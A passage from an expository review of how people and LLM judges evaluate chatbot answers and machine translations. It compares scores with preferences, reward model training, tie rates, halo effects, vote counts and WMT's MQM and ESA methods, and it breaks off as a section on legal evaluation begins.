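This design probably makes the methods look more alike than they are. Annotators scored the answers first, with both in view, and may have wanted their preferences to match the scores. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preference judgments for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs with the widest spread. Quadratically weighted kappa for the preferences was 0.49 before this cleaning and 0.88 at the end. Bansal and colleagues' design has the opposite bias, since it counts every disagreement between two separate groups of annotators as a disagreement between methods.

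### How judgments train a reward model

Developers also use these judgments to train chatbots. Since people can't judge every answer during training, developers first train a reward model, which predicts people's judgments and gives each answer a score, called a reward. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high rewards. A simpler option, called best-of-n, is to have the chatbot write many answers and keep the one with the highest reward.

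Scores and preferences call for different training. With scores, the usual method is regression, in which the reward model tries to predict the score itself. Bansal and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and penalized each prediction by its squared error:

penalty = (predicted score − actual score)²

With preferences, there is no score to predict. The reward model gives a number to each answer, and the penalty depends on the difference:

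penalty = −log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of other answer)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns a difference in rewards into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards as the logarithms of strengths. If the preferred answer's reward is higher by 1, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning and the penalty is 0.31. If its reward is lower by 1, its chance is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty, which amounts to the usual Bradley-Terry fit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the most common way to train reward models.

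The second formula uses only the differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of those rewards would not change its result. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the dataset of scores that Wang and colleagues later extended, points out that an answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another. Regression doesn't have this problem, so it suits developers who want to discard every answer below a fixed standard.

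### Does each evaluation favor its own kind of data?

Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgments to train reward models on, so they trained one on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its preferences, leaving out ties. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by scoring both or by comparing them. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of an ordinary Alpaca answer, counting a tie as half a win.

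| How people evaluated the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Scores | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each evaluation seems to favor the reward model trained on the same kind of data. If so, a developer who trains and tests with the same method will overestimate how much the training helped.

The bottom row can't support that claim. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a gap of 0.7 points is noise. The 5.9-point gap in the top row is about twice its standard error, so it is borderline. The claim depends on the difference between the two gaps, which is 6.6 points with a standard error of about 4. These errors assume that the win rates are independent, but all of them use the same instructions, so the real errors may be somewhat smaller. The human results therefore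 suggest that the advantage of training on preferences shrinks when people give scores, but they don't show that it reverses.

The evidence is stronger with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. When Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different type of reward model, the one trained on scores won by 5.7 points when GPT-3.5 scored the answers and lost by 3.4 when it chose between them. The pattern remained when they converted the scores into preferences and trained both reward models with the same formula, so the formula wasn't the cause. However, GPT-3.5 had also produced the training data. A reward model that has learned how GPT-3.5 scores answers will pick the ones GPT-3.5 scores highly, and human evaluators may score them differently.

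### Training on scores, preferences or both

Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2-Preference judgments to compare the two kinds of training on the same answers. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The figures are the percentage of prompts where the better answer got the higher reward, averaged over four categories.

| Training data | RewardBench |
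|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The weighting multiplies the penalty by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly annotators preferred the answer. With it, preferences did about as well as scores, given a sampling error of roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded. Using both formats gave the best result, but beat scores alone by only 0.7 points. The model trained on scores did well on RewardBench, which tests comparisons, so the training and test formats don't always have to match.

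Preferences had a clearer advantage in a study of AI-generated video. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same annotators scored individual videos from 1 to 5 and compared pairs, judging visual quality, motion and match to the prompt separately. The reward model trained on preferences continued to outperform the one trained on scores as the amount of data grew. But the researchers measured success by how well each model predicted the annotators' preferences, which favored the model trained on them. A fairer test would also have measured how well both models predicted new scores.

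Researchers also disagree about whether to train on ties. Liu and colleagues kept them and used a version of Bradley-Terry with a separate probability for ties. This version gave similar rewards to videos that annotators had called equal, whereas the standard version often gave them very different rewards. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that leaving out tied pairs made its reward models more accurate. Those models were trained on scientists' scores for research hypotheses, converted into comparisons between hypotheses scored by the same scientist. The two results are compatible, because a reward model may gain little from ties if it only has to pick a winner, but needs examples of equal quality if it has to recognize it.

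Using graded preferences such as "slightly better" and "much better" also means deciding how far apart the grades are. Wang and colleagues' weights of 1, 2 and 3 are a guess. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead has the reward model learn the cut-offs between grades from the data. Its main version had the best average in 7 of 12 comparisons with other methods, so it isn't a reliable improvement for picking the preferred answer. It was much better at predicting the strength of a preference. On a seven-point scale, it came within one grade of the annotators' answer for 72.5% of test pairs, compared with 48.7% for the best of three older methods, even with cut-offs fitted to it after training.

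The strength of a preference matters because training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that the best chatbot can't always be identified from preferences without strengths. Suppose one chatbot avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has nicer wording on a second prompt. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical error and the other about the wording. Their preference data are identical, so any training method that uses only those data will select the same chatbot for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

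An ordinary five-point scale doesn't fully solve this, since a one-point gap may not be worth the same on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The annotators said this took 6–10% longer than giving a preference alone. In a simplified experiment with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, training on these amounts favored the model the annotator preferred overall in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on plain preferences. However, the annotators didn't actually have to pay the amounts they gave.

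## Public votes on chatbots, overall and by criterion

Bansal and colleagues varied the method but always asked which answer was better overall. In HUMAINE, a public ranking of chatbots, people always compare two chatbots, sometimes overall and sometimes on a single criterion, so the study covers the top row of the two-by-two table.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a study in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, ran the study. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three rounds (the median was six), the person answered five questions by picking one model or a tie. Four questions were about specific criteria, and the fifth asked for the overall winner.

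The same person answered all five questions about a conversation, so differences between the answers can't come from different raters, as they could in Bansal and colleagues' study.

### Few ties overall, many on trust

| Question | Ties | Davidson's tie parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% | 3.7 |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% (aged 18–34) to 39% (55 and over) | 0.9 to 1.3 |
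| Communication style | 17–20%, depending on age | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Overall winner | 10% | 0.22 |

The fourth criterion, how smoothly the model handled the conversation, fell between trust and the overall winner.

The last column gives the δ of Davidson's model, calculated from the tie rates. If two equal systems tie at rate t, then δ = 2t/(1 − t). For trust, this is 1.3/0.35, or 3.7, so a tie between two equal systems is 3.7 times as likely as a win for the first. For the overall winner, a tie is only about a fifth as likely as a win for the first. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because many of the pairs were unequal and unequal systems tie less often.

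At the δ of 3.7 for trust, ties are so common that they hide large differences in strength between models. One model would have to be nearly 12 times as strong as the other before ties fell to half of the votes. The published scores count a tie as half a win, so frequent ties also bring the scores closer together. A model twice as strong as its opponent would earn 65% of the points on the overall question but only 56% on trust.

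One possible reason people find it so easy to name an overall winner is that several preferences, each too slight to mention, add up to a clear one. People may also care about something outside the four criteria, such as speed, which they could see as the replies appeared. The wording "overall winner" in the question may also encourage them to pick one.

### What a tie on trust might mean

The models may really have been about equally trustworthy, or the conversations may not have tested their trustworthiness. Petrova and colleagues had a language model classify the conversations, and 72% were requests for information. Sports and cooking were among the most common topics, and such topics rarely raise ethical problems.

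People may also have been unable to tell which model was better. The criterion includes reliability, and someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject can't easily see which answer is wrong. It also includes transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so a person who found one model more reliable and the other more careful might have chosen a tie.

If the models tied on trust because they are equally trustworthy, a buyer can choose between them on other grounds. If they tied because the conversations didn't test trust or people couldn't judge it, the ties are little evidence of which model is safer.

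Petrova and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and recommend separate studies with sensitive topics or requests for high-stakes advice. The existing data, in which 13% of conversations were about health and 9% about sports, could provide a first check. If people called ties on trust less often after talking about health than after talking about sports, that would suggest that the topic matters. To find out whether people can tell the models apart on trust, researchers could plant a known error in one model's answer and see whether people still call a tie. Adding an "I can't tell" button would also help.

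### Different criteria and different ages

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Newer models have since replaced most of the 28. The ranking below Gemini depended on the criterion. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and smoothness. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came second on smoothness, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. DeepSeek V3 came second overall but fifth on task performance. The paper names Gemini as the winner on communication style in one passage and DeepSeek in another.

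The trust ranking warrants the most caution. The study's 119,890 answers come from about 24,000 comparisons, of which roughly 21,600 produced an overall winner but only 8,400 a winner on trust. Even on the overall question, many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a drop of several places may mean little.

Age also affected the order. Petrova and colleagues measured how far a model's rank in one group was from its rank across all groups. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

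Separating these effects takes some care, since each participant has an age, an ethnicity and a political affiliation at once. The study used a version of Davidson's model in which a model's skill depends partly on who is judging:

skill for this rater = general skill + (age effect + ethnicity effect + politics effect) / √3

The analysis estimates all the effects together and pulls each one towards zero unless the data support it. It then weights the groups by their share of the population in census data. Chance still affects the ranks, but the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone doesn't easily explain why the ranks changed about twice as much with age as with the other two factors.

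Older people also chose "tie" more often on the overall question, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the qualities that separate models for younger users are less noticeable to older ones. But participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may simply have asked about different things.

Prolific has a commercial interest in these findings. The paper criticizes rankings that rely on self-selected volunteers and argues for representative samples of the kind Prolific sells. The company has published the data, so others can check the results.

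### One impression, many scores

Gemini may have led on so many criteria because it was better at all of them, or because of a halo effect, where people who liked it in general rated it higher on each one. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as physique and intelligence, were suspiciously similar.

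The tie rates limit how strong the halo effect in HUMAINE could have been. Since 65% of comparisons were ties on trust and only 10% were ties overall, at least 55% had an overall winner but a tie on trust. In those cases, people didn't copy their overall verdict. The halo effect looks stronger in the study's pilot, in which 514 people rated chatbots on 30 scales. When the researchers tried to treat task effectiveness and reasoning as separate qualities, the estimated correlation between them was 1.006. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratings gave no evidence that people had told the two apart.

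High correlations can also arise without a halo effect, because a chatbot that reasons badly will also fail at many tasks. Comparing scores across raters can help distinguish the two causes. If accurate outputs really are clearer, one expert's accuracy scores should correlate with another expert's clarity scores about as well as with her own clarity scores. If the correlation between her own two sets of scores is much higher, her general impression probably affected both.

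The three experts from the earlier example pass this test. On average, an expert's accuracy scores correlate at 0.33 with her own clarity scores and at 0.54 with the other experts' accuracy scores, so there is no sign of a halo effect, although four outputs are far too few to be sure. The test can't detect a halo effect that all the raters share, such as one caused by an attractive layout. To detect that kind, researchers need to change one quality at a time. If adding a factual error lowers the clarity score, for example, the raters aren't judging the criteria separately.

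*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) shows how misleading the usual checks can be. It reused scores for 140 English essays, nearly all by learners in Asia. Eighty trained raters had scored every essay overall and then on ten criteria. Bannò and colleagues kept the 12 most consistent raters and used a Rasch model to combine their scores into a reference score for each criterion. They then used rank correlations to measure how well a single rater, chosen at random for each essay, could predict the reference scores, and did the same for language models, including GPT-4.1.

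| Reference score to predict | Rater's score on that criterion | Rater's overall score | GPT-4.1's score on that criterion | GPT-4.1's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Logic | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.91 |

An overall score predicted the panel's view of an essay's logic better than a logic score did. This is partly because raters agreed more about overall quality (alpha of 0.58) than about the criteria (0.41 to 0.54), so overall scores contain less noise. The reference scores for these three criteria also correlated with the panel's overall scores at about 0.98 or more. That may partly reflect a halo effect shared by the 12 raters, which scoring the essays overall first could have encouraged.

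An LLM judge could therefore ignore the criteria, give every essay an overall score, and still appear excellent at judging logic. Bannò and colleagues propose a harder test based on each essay's profile. They put the scores for all ten criteria on a common scale and subtract the essay's average, which leaves its relative strengths and weaknesses. An essay that is well above average on everything, but less so on accuracy, has a relative weakness in accuracy that an overall score can't reveal.

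The test measures how well a rater or model identifies the same strengths and weaknesses as the panel. On a 100-point measure that penalizes false alarms more than omissions, flagging everything would score 12. A single rater averaged 31 for weaknesses and 35 for strengths. The best language models did slightly better, with 34 and 36, but two raters together beat all of them. The criterion scores therefore seem to contain some information beyond overall quality, though not much per rater. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each single rater also belonged to the panel and the researchers used the cut-off that gave the best result.

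### When an LLM judge's criteria overlap

An LLM judge can rate an answer on one criterion without seeing its scores on the others, which rules out one source of the halo effect. For Apertus 1.5, a family of open language models from Switzerland, the developers needed scores for about 6.2 million answers. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how their judge rated each answer for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following in four separate requests. The scores on the four criteria still correlated at 0.84 to 0.92.

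Some of this reflects real differences between the answers. They came from 24 models of very different sizes, and a tiny model tends to be bad at everything. Some prompts are also harder than others. On another dataset, Xu and colleagues removed both effects:

adjusted score = score − average for the prompt − average for the model + overall average

After accounting for prompt difficulty and model quality, correlations between the criteria fell from 0.75–0.85 to 0.64–0.75. These two factors therefore explain some of the similarity between the criteria, but much of it remains.

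The remainder may not be a halo effect either, because the judge's instructions for truthfulness, helpfulness and honesty all reward correct answers, so one factual error should lower all three scores. To get separate information from each criterion, a panel needs definitions that don't overlap.

Xu and colleagues concluded that one criterion was enough for part of their training, and chose helpfulness. On three tests where the judge had to pick the better answer, the criteria did about equally well on average. But in one category of these tests, which checks whether answers stay on topic, the judge was right 87.5% of the time using helpfulness and 76.2% using truthfulness. The choice of criterion may therefore matter for particular kinds of failure, even if it makes little difference for most answers.

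### Do ties mean that two chatbots are equal?

Chatbot Arena users vote only on which response is better overall. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to follow the same scoring rules. Users who can't pick a winner can keep chatting or choose "tie" or "both are bad".

Tang and colleagues found that draws in arena votes depended more on the question than on how close the two chatbots were in strength. Draws were noticeably rarer, by 4–11%, only in the most mismatched tenth of battles. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much stronger link between closeness in strength and draws. Across 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decided votes each, the median draw rate was 11%, but it was 21% among close pairs, where neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decided votes.

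The two studies may have counted draws differently. Draws were roughly three times as common in Tang and colleagues' data, possibly because only their figure includes "both are bad" votes. People probably choose that option more because a question is hard than because the chatbots are evenly matched. Lee's result also rests on only six close pairs. Even for those pairs, voters picked a winner about four times in five, so a single tie is weak evidence that two chatbots are equal.

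### How many votes a close contest needs

A lack of a clear winner is also weak evidence of equality, because there may be too few votes to find one. Suppose that the better chatbot wins a share of 0.5 + m of the decided votes. With n independent votes, the standard error of that share is about 0.5/√n. To have a 90% chance of a significant result at the usual 0.05 level, m must be about 3.24 standard errors (1.96 for significance and 1.28 for the 90% chance). Solving for n gives Lee's formula:

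n ≈ 2.63 / m²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of votes needed. The last two columns below add ties, using HUMAINE's tie rates for the overall winner and for trust.

| Winner's share of decided votes | Decided votes needed | Total votes if 10% are ties | Total votes if 65% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 73 | 190 |
| 60% | 260 | 290 | 750 |
| 55% | 1,100 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
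| 52% | 6,600 | 7,300 | 19,000 |

Most contests in Lee's data were easy to settle. In half of the pairs, the better chatbot won at least 82% of the decided votes, and 26 votes are enough to settle a contest with that margin. The six close pairs needed about 500 votes each, based on their median margin.

HUMAINE averaged only 63 comparisons for each of its 378 possible pairs of chatbots. Its ranking is more precise than this suggests because it also draws on indirect evidence from other pairs, but direct comparisons between two similar chatbots would reveal very little about which is better, especially on trust.

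The formula also assumes that votes are independent. If every pair of votes had a correlation of 0.001, even an unlimited number of votes would be worth no more than 1,000 independent ones. Lee found that correlation between votes on the same prompt wasn't a problem in Chatbot Arena, because almost every vote was on a different prompt.

Choosing better prompts may help more than recruiting more people. Lee compared the Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, and found that preferences varied about a third less from one prompt to the next on MT-Bench. But the typical winning margin was no larger than in the Arena, so the evidence is mixed. If conversations on sensitive topics cut the tie rate for trust from 65% to 30%, the same number of people would produce twice as many decided votes on that criterion.

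## Translations marked for errors, alone and side by side

In the main part of Bansal and colleagues' study, people who scored answers saw one at a time, and people who compared answers saw two. The kind of judgment and the view on the screen therefore changed together, and so did the people. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, pulled these changes apart. The same professional translators judged the same machine translations in three ways:

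- **Marking alone:** the translator sees one translation and marks its errors.
- **Marking side by side:** the translator sees two translations of the same text and marks the errors in both.
- **Simple choice:** the translator sees two translations and says which is better or much better, or that they are about the same, without marking anything.

Between the first method and the second, only the view changes, so any difference should come from seeing the translations together. Between the second and the third, the view stays the same, but an overall verdict replaces a judgment in parts. (It is also a comparison instead of an absolute judgment, so simple choice is still diagonally opposite the other two methods in the two-by-two table.)

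The texts were news articles from the 2023 edition of WMT, a yearly evaluation of translation systems. Eight translators judged the Chinese-to-English translations and ten judged the English-to-German ones. Three translators judged each document, each using all three methods. Judging every possible pair of systems would have cost too much, so for each language pair Song and colleagues picked five pairs that an automatic metric rated as close in quality, since these are the hardest to tell apart.

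### From error marks to a score

The marking follows a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. The translator highlights the faulty words and picks a category, such as accuracy, fluency, style or terminology. She also gives the error a severity, which is major if it significantly changes the meaning and minor if it doesn't. Fixed weights turn the marks into penalty points:

| Error | Points |
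|---|---|
| Text that isn't a translation at all | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |

The points for a passage add up, and a lower total is better. A system's score is the average over all passages and translators. Song and colleagues first rescaled each translator's scores to reduce the effect of differences in how widely translators spread their scores.

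The translator never gives an overall verdict. The weights determine how many clumsy phrases are as bad as one mistranslation, whereas raters who rank outputs judge this for themselves.

The heavy weight on major errors also makes the score sensitive to lapses of attention. Suppose two translations get the same date wrong, a major error. The first also has an awkward phrase, for a total of 6 points, and the second has a misplaced comma, for 5.1. If the translator overlooks the wrong date in the first but catches it in the second, the totals become 1 and 5.1, and the slightly worse translation looks far better.

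### Shared errors

This happened often. Song and colleagues looked at errors in wording shared by two translations, and counted how often a translator who marked the words in one also marked them in the other.

| | Marking alone | Marking side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, systems shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese–English, other pairs of systems | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English–German, systems shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% |
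| English–German, other pairs of systems | 45.6% | 63.5% |

A translator who sees both translations can mark the same words in each, so the large gains in the first and third rows are unsurprising. The other two rows are harder to explain, because consistency rose by 18 to 20 points even between translations that never appeared on the same screen. Song and colleagues suggest that marking translations side by side sharpened the translators' standards. But the translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the rest in 2024, so another year of practice could have had the same effect.

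The extra gain for systems shown together, 21 points for Chinese–English and 16 for English–German, is safer evidence because a year of practice should have helped with systems shown separately too.

### Agreement, ties and cost

To measure agreement, Song and colleagues turned each translator's judgments into a verdict on each pair of passages (first better, second better or tied). Alpha in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. The tie rates are based on the average of the three translators' scores, and "told apart" is the number of pairs of systems whose difference was significant at the 0.05 level.

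| | | Marking alone | Marking side by side | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Alpha | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| | Ties | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| | Systems told apart | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| English–German | Alpha | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| | Ties | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| | Systems told apart | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Song and colleagues conclude that both side-by-side methods raise agreement. Simple choice raises it by at most 0.02 over marking alone, which is too small to mean much. Marking side by side raises it by 0.03 in one language pair and 0.12 in the other. Song and colleagues didn't test any of these differences or give margins of error, and the English–German figures come from only 104 passages. The Chinese–English figures come from 220 of the original 377 passages, because the researchers dropped every passage judged by one translator who marked far more errors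 than the others.

The English–German gain of 0.12, if it is real, required both marking errors and seeing the translations side by side. Either one alone added almost nothing. Song and colleagues think marking errors gives translators something definite to base a verdict on, whereas simply choosing the better translation makes them weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once.

The benefit also seems to depend on length. In the shortest third of the Chinese–English passages, which averaged 13 words, alpha was 0.22 for marking alone and 0.32 for marking side by side. In the longest third, which averaged 53 words, it was 0.20 for marking alone and 0.17 for side by side. English–German translators still agreed more when they marked long passages side by side, but simple choice produced less agreement on those passages than marking alone (0.16 compared with 0.23). The samples are small,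 but these differences are a reason for caution about applying the results to reports of many pages.

Ties were rarest when translators marked one translation at a time. Song and colleagues attribute this to noise. If a translator catches a shared error in only one of two equally good translations, the scores differ when they should tie. Simple choice makes ties easy by offering an "about the same" button. For one pair of English–German systems, translators rated 37% of passages equal by simple choice, 29% when marking side by side and 17% when marking alone. This was the only pair of the ten where the methods disagreed about which system was better, and the simple-choice result wasn't significant.

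Song and colleagues' significance tests don't support their view, based on the ties, that simple choice is less able to detect subtle differences. Simple choice showed a significant difference for 8 of the 10 pairs of systems, compared with 6 for each of the marking methods. For two Chinese–English pairs, simple choice showed a very clear winner (p < 0.001), while marking translations one at a time showed no significant difference. Translators may prefer one version for qualities whose absence from the other adds few or no penalty points. The tests treat passages as independent, although the same three translators judged whole documents, so they probably overstate how clearly all three methods separate the systems.

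The methods disagreed much more on single passages. The table shows how often two methods gave the same verdict, counting a tie under both as a match.

| What changes | Methods compared | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view | Marking alone, marking side by side | 62% | 65% |
| The kind of judgment | Marking side by side, simple choice | 63% | 63% |
| Both | Marking alone, simple choice | 57% | 54% |

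Switching between showing translations alone and side by side changed about as many verdicts as switching the kind of judgment, and switching both changed somewhat more. But nobody repeated a method on the same passages, so we don't know how many verdicts would have changed anyway. Agreement was low (alpha near 0.25), so most of them might have.

Song and colleagues estimate that simply choosing between two translations costs about a third less than marking errors, though they give no timings. It looks like the best value of the three methods for someone who only wants to know which of two systems is better, but it leaves no record of what went wrong. Marking errors side by side may give a better record than marking each translation alone. When the researchers reviewed 50 Chinese–English passages from one system, they found many accuracy errors that translators had marked when they saw two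 translations side by side but missed when they saw one alone.

### Why WMT kept changing its method

WMT's organizers have faced the same choices for two decades, since they have to compare many systems in many languages on a limited budget. In 2006, judges gave separate five-point scores for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original's meaning the translation kept. The main methods since then are:

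| Introduced | Method | Translations on screen | What the judge gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Relative ranking | Five | An order |
| 2016 | Direct assessment | One | A score from 0 to 100 |
| 2021 | MQM | One | Errors, with category and severity |
| 2024 | Error Span Annotation (ESA) | One | Errors, with severity only, then a score from 0 to 100 |
| 2026 | Contrastive ESA | Three | The same as ESA, for each translation |

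Relative ranking replaced the five-point scores because judges agreed better, both with each other and with themselves. But a ranking doesn't show absolute quality, and a system that is often compared with the best ones will look worse than it is. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators can correct for this with a statistical model, but the resulting scores are harder to interpret than a plain average.

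Direct assessment solved both problems, but its individual scores are noisy. According to Song and colleagues, it is reliable when each item gets 15 or more judgments. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, ten annotators with degrees in English scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 16 points.

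More judgments can average out noise, but direct assessment had a worse fault: as systems improved, it ranked high-quality human translations below machine output. In 2021, researchers responded by using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) with expert judges who could see the surrounding text, since subtle errors are easy to miss without expertise or context.

MQM is slow and expensive, and experts often disagree about an error's boundaries, category and severity. ESA, the method in Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, drops the categories to save time. The judge marks the errors first, so that they are fresh in her mind, and then chooses the score herself. This lets her count merits and faults that the MQM weights would miss, though Song and colleagues point out that it also makes the score more subjective. Kocmi, Artemova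 and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used ESA with professional annotators for all but two language pairs.

Who marks the errors may matter as much as the method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA marks with those of highly skilled translators who used a more demanding procedure. The skilled translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's judges had found. WMT's judges had marked only 21% of the errors the skilled translators found, and a separate group using ESA marked 52%. Nobody knows the true number of errors, and some of the extra marks may be matters of taste, but two groups using ESA shouldn't differ this much if the method alone determined what they found.

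### Three translations on one screen

Contrastive ESA keeps ESA's error marks and scores but shows several translations at once, as earlier ranking evaluations did. It doesn't ask for a ranking. Scores go up in steps of 5, and each range has a description. For example, 65 to 80 means that a translation is good and needs only light proofreading, and 20 or less means that it is unusable.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the method before WMT adopted it. Nine machine systems and one human translator each translated 97 passages from English to Japanese, and professional translators judged the results with one, two, three or four translations on screen. The gaps in the table are average differences, in points, between two scores for the same translation. The last column is the mean of the ten published system averages.

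| On screen | Seconds per passage | Gap between two translators | Gap between one translator's own scores | Errors marked per passage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations side by side, which cut the time per passage by 31%. The translator reads the source text only once for all three. However, some of the time was saved because translators marked fewer errors, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. The drop in marked errors also seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that seeing two translations helps translators catch errors they would otherwise miss.

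The evidence for better judgments is weaker than the evidence for faster ones. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the gap between translators shrank by 15%. But the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also shrank by 17%, from 22.4 points to 18.7. If the differences between systems shrink as much as the noise does, the scores are no better at telling systems apart. Zouhar and colleagues also checked how well rankings from part of the data matched the ranking from all of it. The average Kendall's tau was 0.80 with one translation on the screen and 0.81 with three.

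Clearer instructions may have helped about as much as showing translations on the same screen. In a smaller trial, translators judged one translation at a time with either the old ESA instructions or the new ones, which included a tutorial and descriptions of the score ranges. The gap between translators was 15.9 points with the old instructions and 13.4 with the new.

Showing translations side by side can also bring back the old problem of a translation's score depending on which others appear with it. A translation's score fell by about half a point on average when a stronger one was on the screen. This drop is small compared with most differences between systems, and it largely evens out if translations are grouped at random. Song and colleagues saw little sign of the effect. When they had GPT-4's German translations marked next to two different rivals, its two scores were almost the same.

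### The 2026 scores

The plan for WMT26 (2026) covered 23 language pairs and listed contrastive human evaluation among the year's largest changes. Annotators saw three systems' translations at once, along with the rest of the document. After marking the errors in a passage, they gave it a score from 0 to 100.

The organizers also stopped using automatic metrics to decide which systems were good enough for human judges. To make this feasible, they planned dynamic sampling, in which weaker systems get fewer and fewer judgments as the results come in. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) reason in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* that if the goal is to find the best system, judgments that settle which system comes ninth are mostly wasted. One of their rules first judges every system on a few passages, then picks the next system to judge with a probability inversely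 proportional to its current rank. With ten systems, the top-ranked system gets 34% of the later judgments and the lowest-ranked gets 3%.

Systems then have scores for different numbers of passages, and a plain average would be unfair to one that happened to get the hard ones. The paper's remedy is a simple model:

score = quality of the system + effect of the passage + noise

The model fills in the missing scores, so every system's average covers the same passages. It doesn't account for how the other translations on the screen affect a translation's score. This may matter more under dynamic sampling, because the leading systems will increasingly appear alongside each other, which could lower their scores slightly.

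WMT26 also tested how well automatic evaluators could predict the human scores. *Hy-MT3* quotes some of the results, averaged over eight translation directions. One measure takes the score gaps between translations on the same screen and correlates the evaluator's gaps with the human ones. Using gaps cancels out a translator's general harshness. On this measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash, used as an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for chrF, an older metric that counts character sequences shared with a reference translation. The two were much closer when comparing whole systems, scoring 0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match with the human results.

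The correlation of 0.74 also means that at least 0.74², or about 55%, of the variation in the human gaps must come from something other than random noise, since noise doesn't correlate with anything. Most of that is probably quality, though people and language models may also share some tastes, such as a liking for smooth phrasing.

The 2026 scores are harder to compare with those of earlier years. The English–Japanese trial suggests that the new method alone could shift scores substantially. The same translations scored 4 points higher on average when three were shown together on the screen than when one was shown alone, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third. A system whose score rose by 4 points between 2025 and 2026 may therefore not have improved.

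## Legal work scored by rubric and by preference

Song and colleagues had no way to tell which verdict on a translation was right when their three methods produced different ones. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem for legal work by deciding in advance which outputs should be better. They then had 51 lawyers judge the outputs, either with a rubric or by choosing the better of two.

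### An order set in advance

Legal work rarely has a single correct answer. Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* that its quality is a matter of degree, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which answer is better.

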